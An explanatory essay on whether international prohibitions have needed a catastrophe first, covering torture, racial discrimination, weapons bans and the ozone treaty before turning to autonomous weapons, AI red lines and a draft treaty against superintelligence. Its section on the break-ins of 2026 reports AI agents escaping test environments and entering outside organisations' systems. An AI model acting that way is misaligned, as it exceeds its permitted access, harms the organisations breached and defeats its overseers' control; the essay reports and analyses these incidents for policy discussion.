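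The campaign came from Amnesty International, a human rights organisation. Amnesty's *No safe haven for torturers* (2014) links its first global campaign against torture to General Augusto Pinochet's coup in Chile in September 1973, when soldiers held and tortured prisoners in the National Stadium. But Amnesty had launched the campaign in December 1972, so the coup gave urgency to a campaign that was already nine months old. In 1973 Amnesty also published a 225-page report on how governments around the world used beatings, electric shocks and other methods against dissidents.

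The General Assembly adopted its declaration against torture in December 1975. Work on a treaty began soon afterwards, according to Danelius in *Convention against Torture and Other Cruel, Inhuman or Degrading Treatment or Punishment*. The Assembly adopted the convention on 10 December 1984, and it came into force in June 1987, after twenty states had ratified it. It rules out every excuse for torture, including war and superior orders, and requires each party to prosecute or extradite suspects.

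The ban on torture came after centuries of torture, so it was not pre-emptive. But torture was not obviously more common than it had been twenty years earlier when, in 1973, campaigners had begun to document it systematically and governments such as Sweden's, which expected to give up little, were willing to sponsor a text against it.

### Race and self-determination

In 1919 Japan asked for a clause on racial equality in the League of Nations Covenant. Eleven of the seventeen delegates present at the drafting commission voted for a softened version, but Woodrow Wilson, who chaired the commission, ruled that it needed a unanimous vote. Australia, which wanted to keep Asian immigrants out, had strongly opposed the clause.

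The Second World War discredited official racism but did not end it, even in the victorious countries. The larger change came when former colonies joined the United Nations, which grew from 51 members in 1945 to 99 by the end of 1960. Seventeen joined in 1960. In March of that year, South African police had shot dead 69 people at a protest in Sharpeville, which gave the new members an urgent case. The General Assembly adopted a convention against racial discrimination in 1965, and it came into force in 1969. In 1973 the Assembly adopted another that made apartheid, South Africa's system of racial segregation and white rule, a crime. South Africa, Portugal, Britain and the United States voted against it.

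Self-determination means that a people may choose its own political status. In November 1917 Russia's new Bolshevik government called for a peace without annexations and applied the idea to overseas colonies as well as Europe. Wilson soon took up the language of self-determination. In 1920 a League committee of lawyers considered whether the Åland Islands could leave Finland for Sweden and found that self-determination was still not a rule of international law. The UN Charter named it as a principle but let members keep their colonies.

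The Second World War helped to end the empires, mainly by weakening them. Japan drove the Europeans out of much of south-east Asia, Britain and France came out of the war in debt, and nationalists in Indonesia, Vietnam and Algeria fought for independence. In December 1960 the General Assembly declared that all peoples have a right to self-determination. No state voted against, and the main colonial powers were among the nine that abstained. Many of the states that voted in favour had been colonies a few months earlier. In 2019 the International Court of Justice found that the right was already customary law in 1965, when Britain separated the Chagos Islands from Mauritius.

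It is still the most disputed norm on the Commission's list. Tladi (2024), in *The UN ILC's Draft Conclusions on the Peremptory Norms*, identifies it as the main reason the General Assembly could not agree on a resolution about the Commission's work in 2022. China, Morocco, Cameroon and Russia blocked a compromise text, all but Russia because of the list. Tladi notes that all four states faced accusations of breaching norms on the list. The Assembly's legal committee approved a resolution without a vote in November 2023 (UN General Assembly, *Report of the International Law Commission*, 2023).

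### Were slavery and colonial rule slow catastrophes?

A defender of the catastrophe claim can reply that slavery and colonial rule were slow catastrophes. That description of the harm is hard to dispute. Traders forced about 12.5 million Africans onto ships across the Atlantic, and nearly two million died on the way. If harm on that scale counts as a catastrophe however long it takes, every norm on the list followed one.

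But this reply removes most of the claim's content. The slave trade was as wrong in 1700 as in 1807, so the harm alone can't explain why the bans came when they did. Campaigns, revolts, British naval power and the votes of new states explain the timing much better. If a catastrophe has to be a recent event that the negotiators had in mind, slavery, racial discrimination and self-determination are counterexamples to the strong version of the claim, and torture is at least a partial one.

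The narrower claim that none of the eight prohibitions came before the harm it forbids still holds. This may be partly because lawyers are more likely to call a rule fundamental once people have seen what happens without it. A rule that had worked from the start might never seem important enough to list.

Even if the harm counts as a slow catastrophe, the law generally took longer to respond to it. Apart from the ban on bombing civilians, the prohibitions that followed wars took between 3 and 30 years, while the others took between 28 and 113. One likely reason is that the victims had less say in making the law. Many of the governments that wrote the law in 1945 had themselves been invaded, whereas enslaved and colonised people had no delegates at the conferences of 1815 or 1919. The law changed only after a powerful state took up their cause or they had governments of their own.

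## Have states banned a dangerous technology before it did mass harm?

Governments have banned some weapons and technologies before they did mass harm, although none of the eight peremptory norms came before the harm it forbids. Most of these early bans have held, but the states that joined them usually gave up little, and the 1899 ban on gas shells failed in the First World War.

| Ban | States | What they gave up | Did it hold? |
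|---|---|---|---|
| Exploding bullets, 1868 | 17 signatories | A new Russian bullet | Mostly, against people |
| Gas shells, 1899 | Most powers, Britain from 1907, never the United States | A weapon nobody had built | No |
| Expanding bullets, 1899 | Most powers, Britain from 1907, never the United States | A bullet already in British use | Mostly, between armies |
| Bombing from balloons, 1899 | Most powers, but not Britain | Five years of inaccurate bombing | It lapsed |
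| Military activity in Antarctica, 1959 | 58 | Bases and weapons tests | Yes |
| Weapons of mass destruction in orbit, 1967 | More than 110 | An inferior way to deliver warheads | Yes, as far as anyone knows |
| Nuclear weapons on the seabed, 1971 | More than 90, but not France | Fixed launchers under the sea | Yes, as far as anyone knows |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Nearly 190 | A whole class of weapon | No, the Soviet Union cheated |
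| Environmental modification, 1977 | Nearly 80 | Large-scale weather and climate warfare | Yes, but hardly tested |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | About 110 | Weapons close to production | Yes, as far as anyone knows |
| Human cloning, 2005 | 84 votes for, 34 against | Nothing binding | No confirmed births |

### Bullets and balloons

In 1863 the Russian army developed a bullet that exploded on hitting something hard, so that soldiers could blow up ammunition wagons. A version from 1867 also exploded in soft targets, including human bodies. The Russian government didn't want to use the new bullet against soldiers or have it used against its own, and invited other governments to renounce it. Seventeen states did so at St Petersburg in December 1868. They promised not to use explosive projectiles lighter than 400 grams in wars with one another, so the ban didn't cover their artillery shells. They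 gave up very little, because an ordinary bullet could already disable a man. They also agreed to consult again as science produced new weapons.

At The Hague in 1899, states adopted three declarations on new weapons, including a ban on dropping explosives from balloons. William Crozier, an American delegate, suggested limiting the ban to five years. He argued that balloons were then too inaccurate to use humanely but might become accurate enough to shorten wars. By 1907 balloons looked more useful, and France, Germany, Japan and Russia did not sign the renewal. Italian airmen dropped bombs on Libya in 1911.

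British troops had already used expanding bullets in India and Sudan before states banned them, so the ban was not really pre-emptive. Lena Trabucco, a scholar of military law at the University of Copenhagen, writes in an essay for the Hoover Institution that many colonial powers thought the ban covered only wars between European nations. The text partly supported this reading, because the ban applied only when both sides had joined it.

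### Poison gas

In 1899, before any army had a working gas shell, the parties to the Hague declaration agreed not to use projectiles "the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". Captain Alfred Mahan, the American naval delegate, refused to support the ban. He said that people had once called firearms and torpedoes cruel too, and that choking men with gas was no worse than drowning hundreds of sailors by sinking their ship at night. He also thought it was too early to judge a weapon that nobody had built.

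The 1899 Hague declaration covered only projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread gas. In October 1914 German guns fired shells near Neuve-Chapelle that contained both an irritant powder and shrapnel, so spreading the irritant was not their only purpose. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres, German troops opened almost 6,000 cylinders and let the wind carry about 150 tonnes of chlorine towards the French lines. Germany could argue that it had used no banned projectile because the troops had released the gas without firing anything. It also accused France of using gas first, and French soldiers had used tear gas in 1914.

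The German argument was legally weak, because the Hague rules on land warfare, which Germany had also accepted, forbade "poison or poisoned weapons". Better wording would probably not have prevented gas warfare, because the German generals wanted a way to break the deadlock in the trenches. Britain released chlorine at Loos that September, and by 1916 both sides were firing shells that the declaration plainly covered. Gas killed roughly 90,000 soldiers in the war and injured about a million.

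The Geneva Protocol of June 1925 closed the loopholes in the earlier wording by banning the use in war of poisonous gases and any similar liquid, material or device, however delivered. Its parties could still make and store gas. Britain, France, the Soviet Union and others reserved the right to use it against a state that used it first or had not joined. These reservations turned the Protocol into a ban on first use. The United States signed in 1925 but did not ratify until 1975.

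The armies fighting in Europe in the Second World War had large stocks of gas but did not use it on the battlefield. Fear of retaliation probably explains this better than the Geneva Protocol does. Germany alone had nerve agents, and its experts wrongly assumed that the Allies had them too. Governments used gas more freely against victims who could not retaliate with it, as Italy did in Ethiopia and Japan did in China. Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran in the 1980s, and in March 1988 it killed thousands of Kurds in a chemical attack on the town of Halabja.

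The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans making, keeping, transferring and using chemical weapons. It treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose, in a type and quantity suited to that purpose. Chlorine is therefore legal for purifying water but not in a bomb. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit military sites and civilian factories, and by July 2023 they had confirmed that the parties had destroyed all their declared stocks, more than 70,000 tonnes.

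Inspectors can expose violations more easily than stop them. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and gave up the stocks it declared. OPCW investigators later found that its air force had continued to use sarin and chlorine.

States took 94 years to get from the 1899 Hague declaration on gas to a ban with inspectors. In that time there were two world wars and the gas attack on Halabja, but the Cold War also ended, and the United States and the Soviet Union no longer needed gas to deter each other. The political scientist Richard Price argues that the 1899 declaration helped because it marked gas as a forbidden weapon before any army depended on it. If he is right, a pre-emptive ban can fail in its first war and still make a later ban easier.

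### Antarctica, orbit and the seabed

Seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica in the 1950s, and some of the claims overlapped. In 1952 Argentine troops fired over the heads of a British party landing at Hope Bay. Under the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, set the claims aside without giving them up. They banned military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions on the continent, and allowed each other to inspect their stations at any time.

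The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit followed a more direct warning. In July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb 400 kilometres above the Pacific and damaged several satellites. In October 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the UN General Assembly called on states not to put weapons of mass destruction in orbit. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 made this binding.

Orbit was already a poor place to keep a warhead. A satellite passes over its target only at certain times and is hard to maintain, while a missile on the ground can be ready to launch at any time. The Outer Space Treaty did not ban ground-based missiles. It also left room for a Soviet system that would have carried a warhead through part of an orbit before bringing it down. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, said in 1967 that this system would not break the treaty because the warhead would not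 complete a full orbit.

The seabed treaty of 1971 was even easier to agree on. It did not restrict submarines, which could already carry nuclear missiles and, unlike launchers fixed to the sea floor, could move and hide.

The Option Space cites the Antarctic and space treaties as agreements that states negotiated before major disasters. Neither place had seen such a disaster, but the negotiators already knew what a nuclear weapon did to a city. The treaties kept a proven danger out of new places, so they are weaker evidence than they first appear against the claim that prohibitions need a catastrophe first. The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit may be under strain. In April 2024 Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution reaffirming it, after the United States accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon to attack satellites.

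### Germs, weather, lasers and clones

The 1925 Protocol also banned germ warfare, at Poland's suggestion and before any modern army had used it on a large scale. Japan had signed the Protocol but not ratified it, and its army spread plague and other diseases in China during the Second World War. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 therefore came after serious harm, though less than its drafters feared.

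President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in November 1969, although the United States had a working arsenal. Nuclear weapons already deterred attack, and cheap germ weapons would mostly have helped poorer countries. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned developing, making and keeping biological weapons but provided no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it, then greatly expanded its secret programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed bad meat until President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992. Governments tried to add inspections to the convention, but the United States rejected the draft agreement in 2001.

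The United States seeded clouds over Laos and Vietnam from 1967 to 1972, hoping heavier rain would wash out North Vietnam's supply routes. It isn't clear how much extra rain fell. The environmental modification convention of 1977 bans manipulating nature as a weapon only if the effects are widespread, long-lasting or severe, so small-scale rainmaking may still be legal. The treaty also covers artificial earthquakes and tidal waves, which nobody knew how to cause.

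Blinding lasers are the clearest case of a pre-emptive ban on a weapon. By 1995 the US Army was preparing to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could blind soldiers, and a Chinese company was offering another for sale. Sweden and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had campaigned against such weapons since the 1980s. In October 1995 the Pentagon cancelled the rifle laser, and governments adopted the ban as a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons.

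The protocol bans lasers designed to cause permanent blindness "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions". The second half of that phrase closes the loophole left by the words "sole object" in 1899. Armies kept their laser rangefinders and target markers, and the protocol doesn't cover blindness that these cause by accident.

Almost every government opposed cloning human babies, but they failed to agree on a treaty banning it. France and Germany proposed one in 2001, after the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. The United States, Costa Rica and others insisted on also banning the cloning of embryos for medical research, while Britain, Belgium and others wanted to allow it. The UN General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration in March 2005. Many countries have banned the cloning of babies in their own law, and nobody has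 confirmed the birth of a cloned child.

### The ozone layer

States agreed the Montreal Protocol of 1987, an environmental treaty rather than a weapons ban, after scientists had measured damage but before anyone could point to mass harm. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. The Option Space describes ten years of successful lobbying by the chemical industry against regulation. In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third each spring.

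By then, the UN's environment programme already had a forum for negotiations, and the chemical company DuPont had begun to see a profit in substitutes and came to support regulation. Governments first agreed to halve CFC consumption by 1999, then strengthened the rules. The Protocol restricted trade with states that stayed out, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. Every country has since joined, and they have phased out 98 per cent of ozone-destroying substances compared with 1990.

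The cause of the Antarctic ozone hole was still in dispute while governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol, although The Option Space lists a clear cause among its conditions for agreement. Aircraft were collecting the decisive measurements in the weeks around the signing. Governments acted on a well-supported theory, and it helped that acting had become affordable.

### What separates the bans that held

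Five explanations for such bans come up often: the technology had little military value, the ban defined it narrowly, others could check compliance, few states could build the technology, or the great powers were willing to ban it. The ratings below are judgements, some made with the benefit of hindsight.

| Ban | Low military value | Narrow definition | Easy to check | Few capable states | Great powers willing | Held |
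|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas shells, 1899 | Unknown | Yes | Only after use | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Gas, 1993 | By then, yes | No | Yes, with inspectors | No | Yes | Mostly |
| Antarctica | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Orbit | Yes | Yes | Not before launch | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seabed | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Biological weapons | Disputed | No | No | No | Only in public | No |
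| Blinding lasers | Fairly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Low military value is the explanation that best fits the early bans. The biological weapons case suggests that the great powers also have to agree that a weapon has little value. Nixon thought germ weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal, but Soviet planners evidently disagreed. Governments can also misjudge a weapon's value, as those that gave up poison gas in 1899 did.

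A narrow definition makes governments more willing to sign a ban, because they know which weapons they can keep, but it also makes the ban easier to evade. The protocol on blinding lasers shows that careful drafting can limit evasion. Inspection seems to matter most when a weapon is useful and many countries can make it. The laser ban has no inspections, whereas the ban on chemical weapons became much stronger once it had inspectors. The number of countries able to make a weapon explains less about whether a ban holds, since the gas ban failed in 1915 even though few countries had a chemical industry like Germany's.

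The great powers' willingness to agree is hard to separate from the other four causes. They agreed because they gave up little by accepting the ban, so counting their agreement as another cause explains almost nothing more.

States gave up almost nothing under the seabed ban, the orbital ban or the convention on environmental warfare. Claimant states gave up a little more in Antarctica, where they had to leave their claims unsettled. The United States made real concessions when it gave up a working biological arsenal and a laser it was about to buy, but its generals had better weapons for the same jobs. Giving up chemical weapons looked like a large sacrifice, but both superpowers had stopped relying on them by 1993.

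States agreed to a short, binding ban on blinding lasers before the weapons had caused any mass blinding, which refutes the claim that a prohibition always needs a catastrophe first. It does not refute the narrower claim that no great power has given up a weapon it considered important before that weapon did mass harm. But great powers have seldom given up such weapons afterwards either, as the history of nuclear weapons shows. The value of the weapon therefore seems to explain more than the timing of the harm.

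### Autonomous weapons in 2026

Governments are now discussing autonomous weapons under the same convention that produced the laser ban. The draft *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) describes such a weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. That description would not cover a drone whose pilot approves each strike.

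There may still be time for a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons. In August 2026 experts told Al-Monitor that nobody had confirmed the use of one directly against people. Activists quoted in CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say armies in a few conflicts have already used drones that can strike on their own, though not widely.

The CCW has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) blames Russia, the United States, India and Israel for preventing a majority from opening treaty negotiations at the 2021 review conference. Two years later the parties asked an expert group to draft elements of an instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. The group met for thirty days over three years and adopted its report by consensus in September 2026.

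The report contains a description of the weapons, a requirement for human judgement and control, and restrictions on systems that cannot comply with the laws of war. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says Russia, the United States and others insisted on weakening the report. The final text omits references to ethics, predictability and the weapons' design and development.

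The omission of design may matter most, because a rule that applies only to use takes effect after engineers have made many of the choices that determine how a weapon behaves. Asaf Lubin, an American law professor, argues in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum* that the law of war mostly reacts to violations and neglects peacetime, when engineers make many of those choices.

At a preparatory meeting that September, Russia said it saw no convincing case for preventive restrictions and that the weapons could reduce the harm of war, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Crozier had made a similar point about balloons in 1899. Banning a weapon that really was more accurate could lead to more civilian deaths. But aircraft became more accurate after 1899, and they also killed hundreds of thousands of civilians.

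Austria, Brazil and five other countries proposed negotiating a draft protocol on AI weapons during 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who would chair the CCW committee, then suggested finishing it by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). In a UN General Assembly committee on 29 October, 163 countries voted for a resolution on these weapons.

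The review conference met in Geneva from 16 November. Russia delayed the opening by objecting to the agenda, and the United States proposed spending five years on optional guidelines, according to KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026). Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, as Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) reports. The talks ended in a compromise before dawn on 21 November.

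The expert group now has two years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The conference president said some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted that governments had not agreed to negotiate one.

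Supporters of a treaty have other routes. Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition of campaign groups, points out that under Article 8 of the CCW a majority of the parties, at least 65, can call a negotiating conference. By September, 70 parties had backed negotiations. But Article 8 requires new protocols to be adopted the same way as the convention itself, by consensus, so an opponent could still block the final text. Governments could also negotiate outside the convention, as they did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty, and several European countries have recently left the landmine ban because they fear Russia.

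### Trabucco's case for acting first

In her Hoover Institution essay, Trabucco concludes that "waiting for disaster leaves law behind". She wants governments to adapt the law of war to AI before a first catastrophe creates the political will to do so. She argues that a rule also needs credible checks and an institution that can enforce it, which the ban on chemical weapons had after 1993 and the ban on expanding bullets never had.

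Her own account gives strong reasons to doubt that governments will act in time:

- They have no universally agreed definition of an autonomous weapon.
- Companies write much of the software for civilian use, and armies can adapt it.
- Major powers fear falling behind their rivals.
- Algorithms leave few physical traces, so inspectors would have little to count.

She adds that attempts to ban a technology usually collapse once it becomes central to military power.

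Her history of gas begins with the First World War and leaves out the 1899 declaration. Including it would weaken her claim that early law does better, because early law on gas failed and the ban with inspectors came after several disasters. The obstacles she describes fit the wider record better than her conclusion does. The September report has since given governments a shared description of the weapons, but the other obstacles remain, and Russia and the United States still oppose binding rules.

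The strongest part of her argument is about military value. The Pentagon could cancel its blinding laser in 1995 because no American unit yet depended on it. If governments wait to ban autonomous weapons until armies have built their tactics around them, those armies will have to give up much more, whether or not a catastrophe has happened by then.

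## How far have prohibitions on dangerous AI got without a catastrophe?

Campaigners want governments to ban autonomous weapons and other uses of AI before armies and companies depend on them. As of December 2026, no worldwide treaty forbids any use or behaviour of AI. The European Union has a binding list of banned practices, the United States and China have made one joint statement on AI and nuclear weapons, and almost everything else is voluntary.

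### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

In September 2025, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines. A red line is a specific use or behaviour of AI that is to be forbidden everywhere. The call urges governments to reach a political agreement on such prohibitions, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026.

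More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed. They include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate. OpenAI's chief scientist, Anthropic's head of information security and the Chinese AI developer Z.ai also signed. The heads of state and ministers who support it have all left office.

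The organisers do not endorse any particular prohibition, but they give examples of two kinds:

- Red lines on uses would stop people from handing nuclear launch decisions to AI, killing with weapons that no human meaningfully controls, running mass surveillance or social scoring, passing AI off as human, manipulating large populations, or generating sexual images of children.
- Red lines on behaviours would rule out systems that help to make weapons of mass destruction, attack critical infrastructure, copy or improve themselves without permission, or can't be shut down once people lose control of them.

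Bans on uses of AI look more like the older law than bans on AI behaviour do. A general knows whether he has let a machine choose targets, much as he knows whether he has ordered a gas attack. But a company may not know whether its model can copy itself until somebody tests it, so a ban on behaviour needs agreement on tests as well as wording.

The organisers planned for governments to endorse a first list at a summit in Delhi in February 2026 and refine it at a UN meeting in Geneva in July. By December, a General Assembly resolution or a joint statement by willing ministers would open the way to treaty negotiations. In their account of the first months, the organisers describe six workshops and contacts with diplomats from more than twenty countries, but name no government that had endorsed a list. The same six areas of risk came up at every workshop, which they take as a sign of convergence.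 But people who attend a workshop on red lines are a friendly audience, and a heading such as "loss of control" is easier to agree on than a definition.

Governments have only weeks left and have not reached the agreement. On 24 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, was still urging them to set up safeguards within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). He leaves office at the end of December.

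### A draft treaty against superintelligence

The Global Call leaves the drafting to diplomats, but Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like today's methods. Their treaty would stop its development until that danger has passed, possibly for decades.

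The limits rely on counting FLOP, the individual arithmetic operations that a computer performs while training a model.

| Articles | What they would do |
|---|---|
| I | Forbid parties to build superintelligence or let anyone under their jurisdiction build it, and require them not to obstruct reasonable measures to stop outsiders |
| II | Define superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity |
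| III | Put an Executive Council, initially the United States and China, in charge of a technical body |
| IV | Ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and require approval from American and Chinese inspectors for runs above 10^22 |
| V | Move every large group of AI chips into declared, monitored facilities within 120 days |
| VI–VII | Track new chips and verify what people use chips for |
| VIII–IX | Restrict research that leads towards superintelligence, and check that researchers comply |
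| X | Provide for shared intelligence, inspections at short notice and protection for whistleblowers |
| XI–XII | Settle disputes, and allow "protective actions" against violators |
| XIII | Test models trained between the two limits |

The prohibition in Article I is nearly as short as Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, but Article II shows why the treaty needs much more than a prohibition. It would be unsafe to build a system to find out whether it could destroy humanity, and nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. The draft therefore uses the amount of computing as a proxy for danger, and presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence.

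Article V would let people own up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, without monitoring. One H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second, so 16 of them running at full speed would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need about two years to reach 10^24. Someone with so few chips could therefore hardly train a forbidden model in secret.

That protection would weaken if researchers kept finding better methods. The paper by Scher and colleagues cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After one year, a run at the 10^24 limit would match a run of 3 × 10^24 today. The Chinese company DeepSeek used that much for a model near the state of the art in 2025. After four years, a run at the limit would match one 81 times as large today. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea", but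 they think a cap on computing would fail without them.

They also accept that their plan would give up useful technology and the American lead in AI, and that a government could abuse its power to monitor researchers. They answer that without a treaty, between one and ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. They say governments do not yet have the political will to sign, and propose starting with measures to build confidence.

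Article III shares a weakness with the Security Council. The Executive Council approves inspections at short notice, and its decisions need consensus, so on the face of the text either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own facilities. The draft tries to make up for this by letting each country use its own intelligence services to check the other.

The researchers cite the ban on blinding lasers as a precedent for forbidding a technology before it exists. But the US Army lost little by giving up blinding lasers, while AI is the technology that Washington and Beijing compete over most. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which the researchers also cite, may be a closer precedent because the great powers scrapped dozens of warships they valued. The treaty lasted about fourteen years.

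### When would the limits end?

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), a workshop paper from July, ETH Zürich researcher Lennart Finke asks how governments would decide that such limits were no longer necessary. He assumes that China and the members of NATO have capped the computing used in training, and that some country outside the agreement might catch up. He also assumes that no government can switch off another's chips, so the main reason to comply would be to protect one's reputation.

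Finke looked at arms control and environmental treaties from 1922 to 2017 and found none that specified conditions for ending the whole treaty. He then graded possible conditions on whether they would track the real risk, whether everyone could verify them, how much freedom they would leave to governments, and whether they had precedents.

A fixed time limit is easy to verify but doesn't measure the risk. Progress in safety research and in society's ability to cope tracks the risk best, but governments may not agree on how to measure it. Finke doubts that a period without AI accidents is good evidence that governments could lift the limits, because somebody who wanted to keep them could cause accidents, and calm under the limits doesn't show what would happen without them.

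Finke recommends limits that last five years. During that time a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing them, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limits by two years or end them. The Vienna Convention on the ozone layer committed governments to research and left binding limits to the later Montreal Protocol. Finke would impose limits first because AI develops so quickly.

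A state could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because that is the fastest anyone has built a large data centre, so members would have time to respond if an outsider started one. About seven in ten of 86 other agreements require longer notice. He would drop the right to withdraw if no outsider could catch up, and points to the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. But Japan gave notice in 1934 that it was ending that treaty, and the treaty's limits lapsed two years later.

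Finke's example of a treaty with no exit is the UN Charter. Governments could make the ban on force permanent because nobody expects invasion to become safe. Many governments that might sign a cap on computing would hope to lift it one day, so it would be a different kind of rule from the prohibitions of 1945. Finke thinks bans on specific abilities, such as an AI copying itself without human help, might need no end date if researchers could define those abilities precisely enough. The Global Call proposes bans of this kind.

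### What is already forbidden

The strongest existing prohibitions are in the European Union's AI Act, and have applied since February 2025. The Act bans, among other things:

- social scoring
- AI that manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities in ways that cause significant harm
- predicting that somebody will commit a crime from a profile of their personality alone
- building facial recognition databases by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras
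- reading emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons.

A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In July 2026 the EU added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, which took effect on 2 December, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

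The EU AI Act's original list of banned practices was adopted without a catastrophe, which counts against the strongest version of the claim that prohibitions need one first, though only within one region. As with the early weapons bans, governments kept most of what they wanted. Police may still use live facial recognition to look for certain suspects and victims, and the Act does not apply to military or national security uses. The list does not ban any model for being too capable, though developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce the risks.

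Other texts apply more widely but require less. In 2021 all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a non-binding recommendation against using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. The Council of Europe opened a binding convention on AI and human rights for signature in September 2024. It calls on each party to consider whether some uses need a ban, but it doesn't list uses that all parties must ban.

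Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the closest the two leading AI powers have come to a shared red line. The statement included no means of verification, and neither country was known to be planning to give up that control. It was pre-emptive, since no machine had ever launched a nuclear weapon.

Companies have set some limits of their own. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading developers promised to set thresholds beyond which they would consider a model's risks intolerable. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to remove limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War. A company can change such limits whenever it likes, and if it keeps them, a rival can take the contract.

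### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own over many steps, when they escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. Anthropic then found that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Meta disclosed a similar case, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

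Nobody died in these incidents, so they were warning shots rather than catastrophes. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which advises the UN, said that the Hugging Face break-in exposed the "unravelling" of existing safeguards (quoted in The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, 2026).

The break-ins also affect the case for the draft treaty, which would limit the training of new models but leave existing ones in use. These companies had already trained the models that got out. Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that if a trained system could cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments would also have to control its use, which would be more invasive. The break-ins were far from catastrophic, but they show that models can do harm without further training.

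### The official response

| Date | Response | Was it under way before July? |
|---|---|---|
| 21 September | UN panel's brief on AI safety and loss of human control | The panel was |
| 21 September | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | No sign of it |
| 25 September | US-China dialogue and channel for reporting AI incidents | Partly, since the two presidents had already discussed AI guardrails |
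| 29 September | White House accord with six companies | No sign of it |
| 9 November | Paris declaration by governments and companies | Partly, since France had made AI safety a priority for its year chairing the G7 |
| 21 November | Two more years of talks on autonomous weapons | Yes, since 2014 |

None of these is a binding prohibition, and only the talks on autonomous weapons might lead to one.

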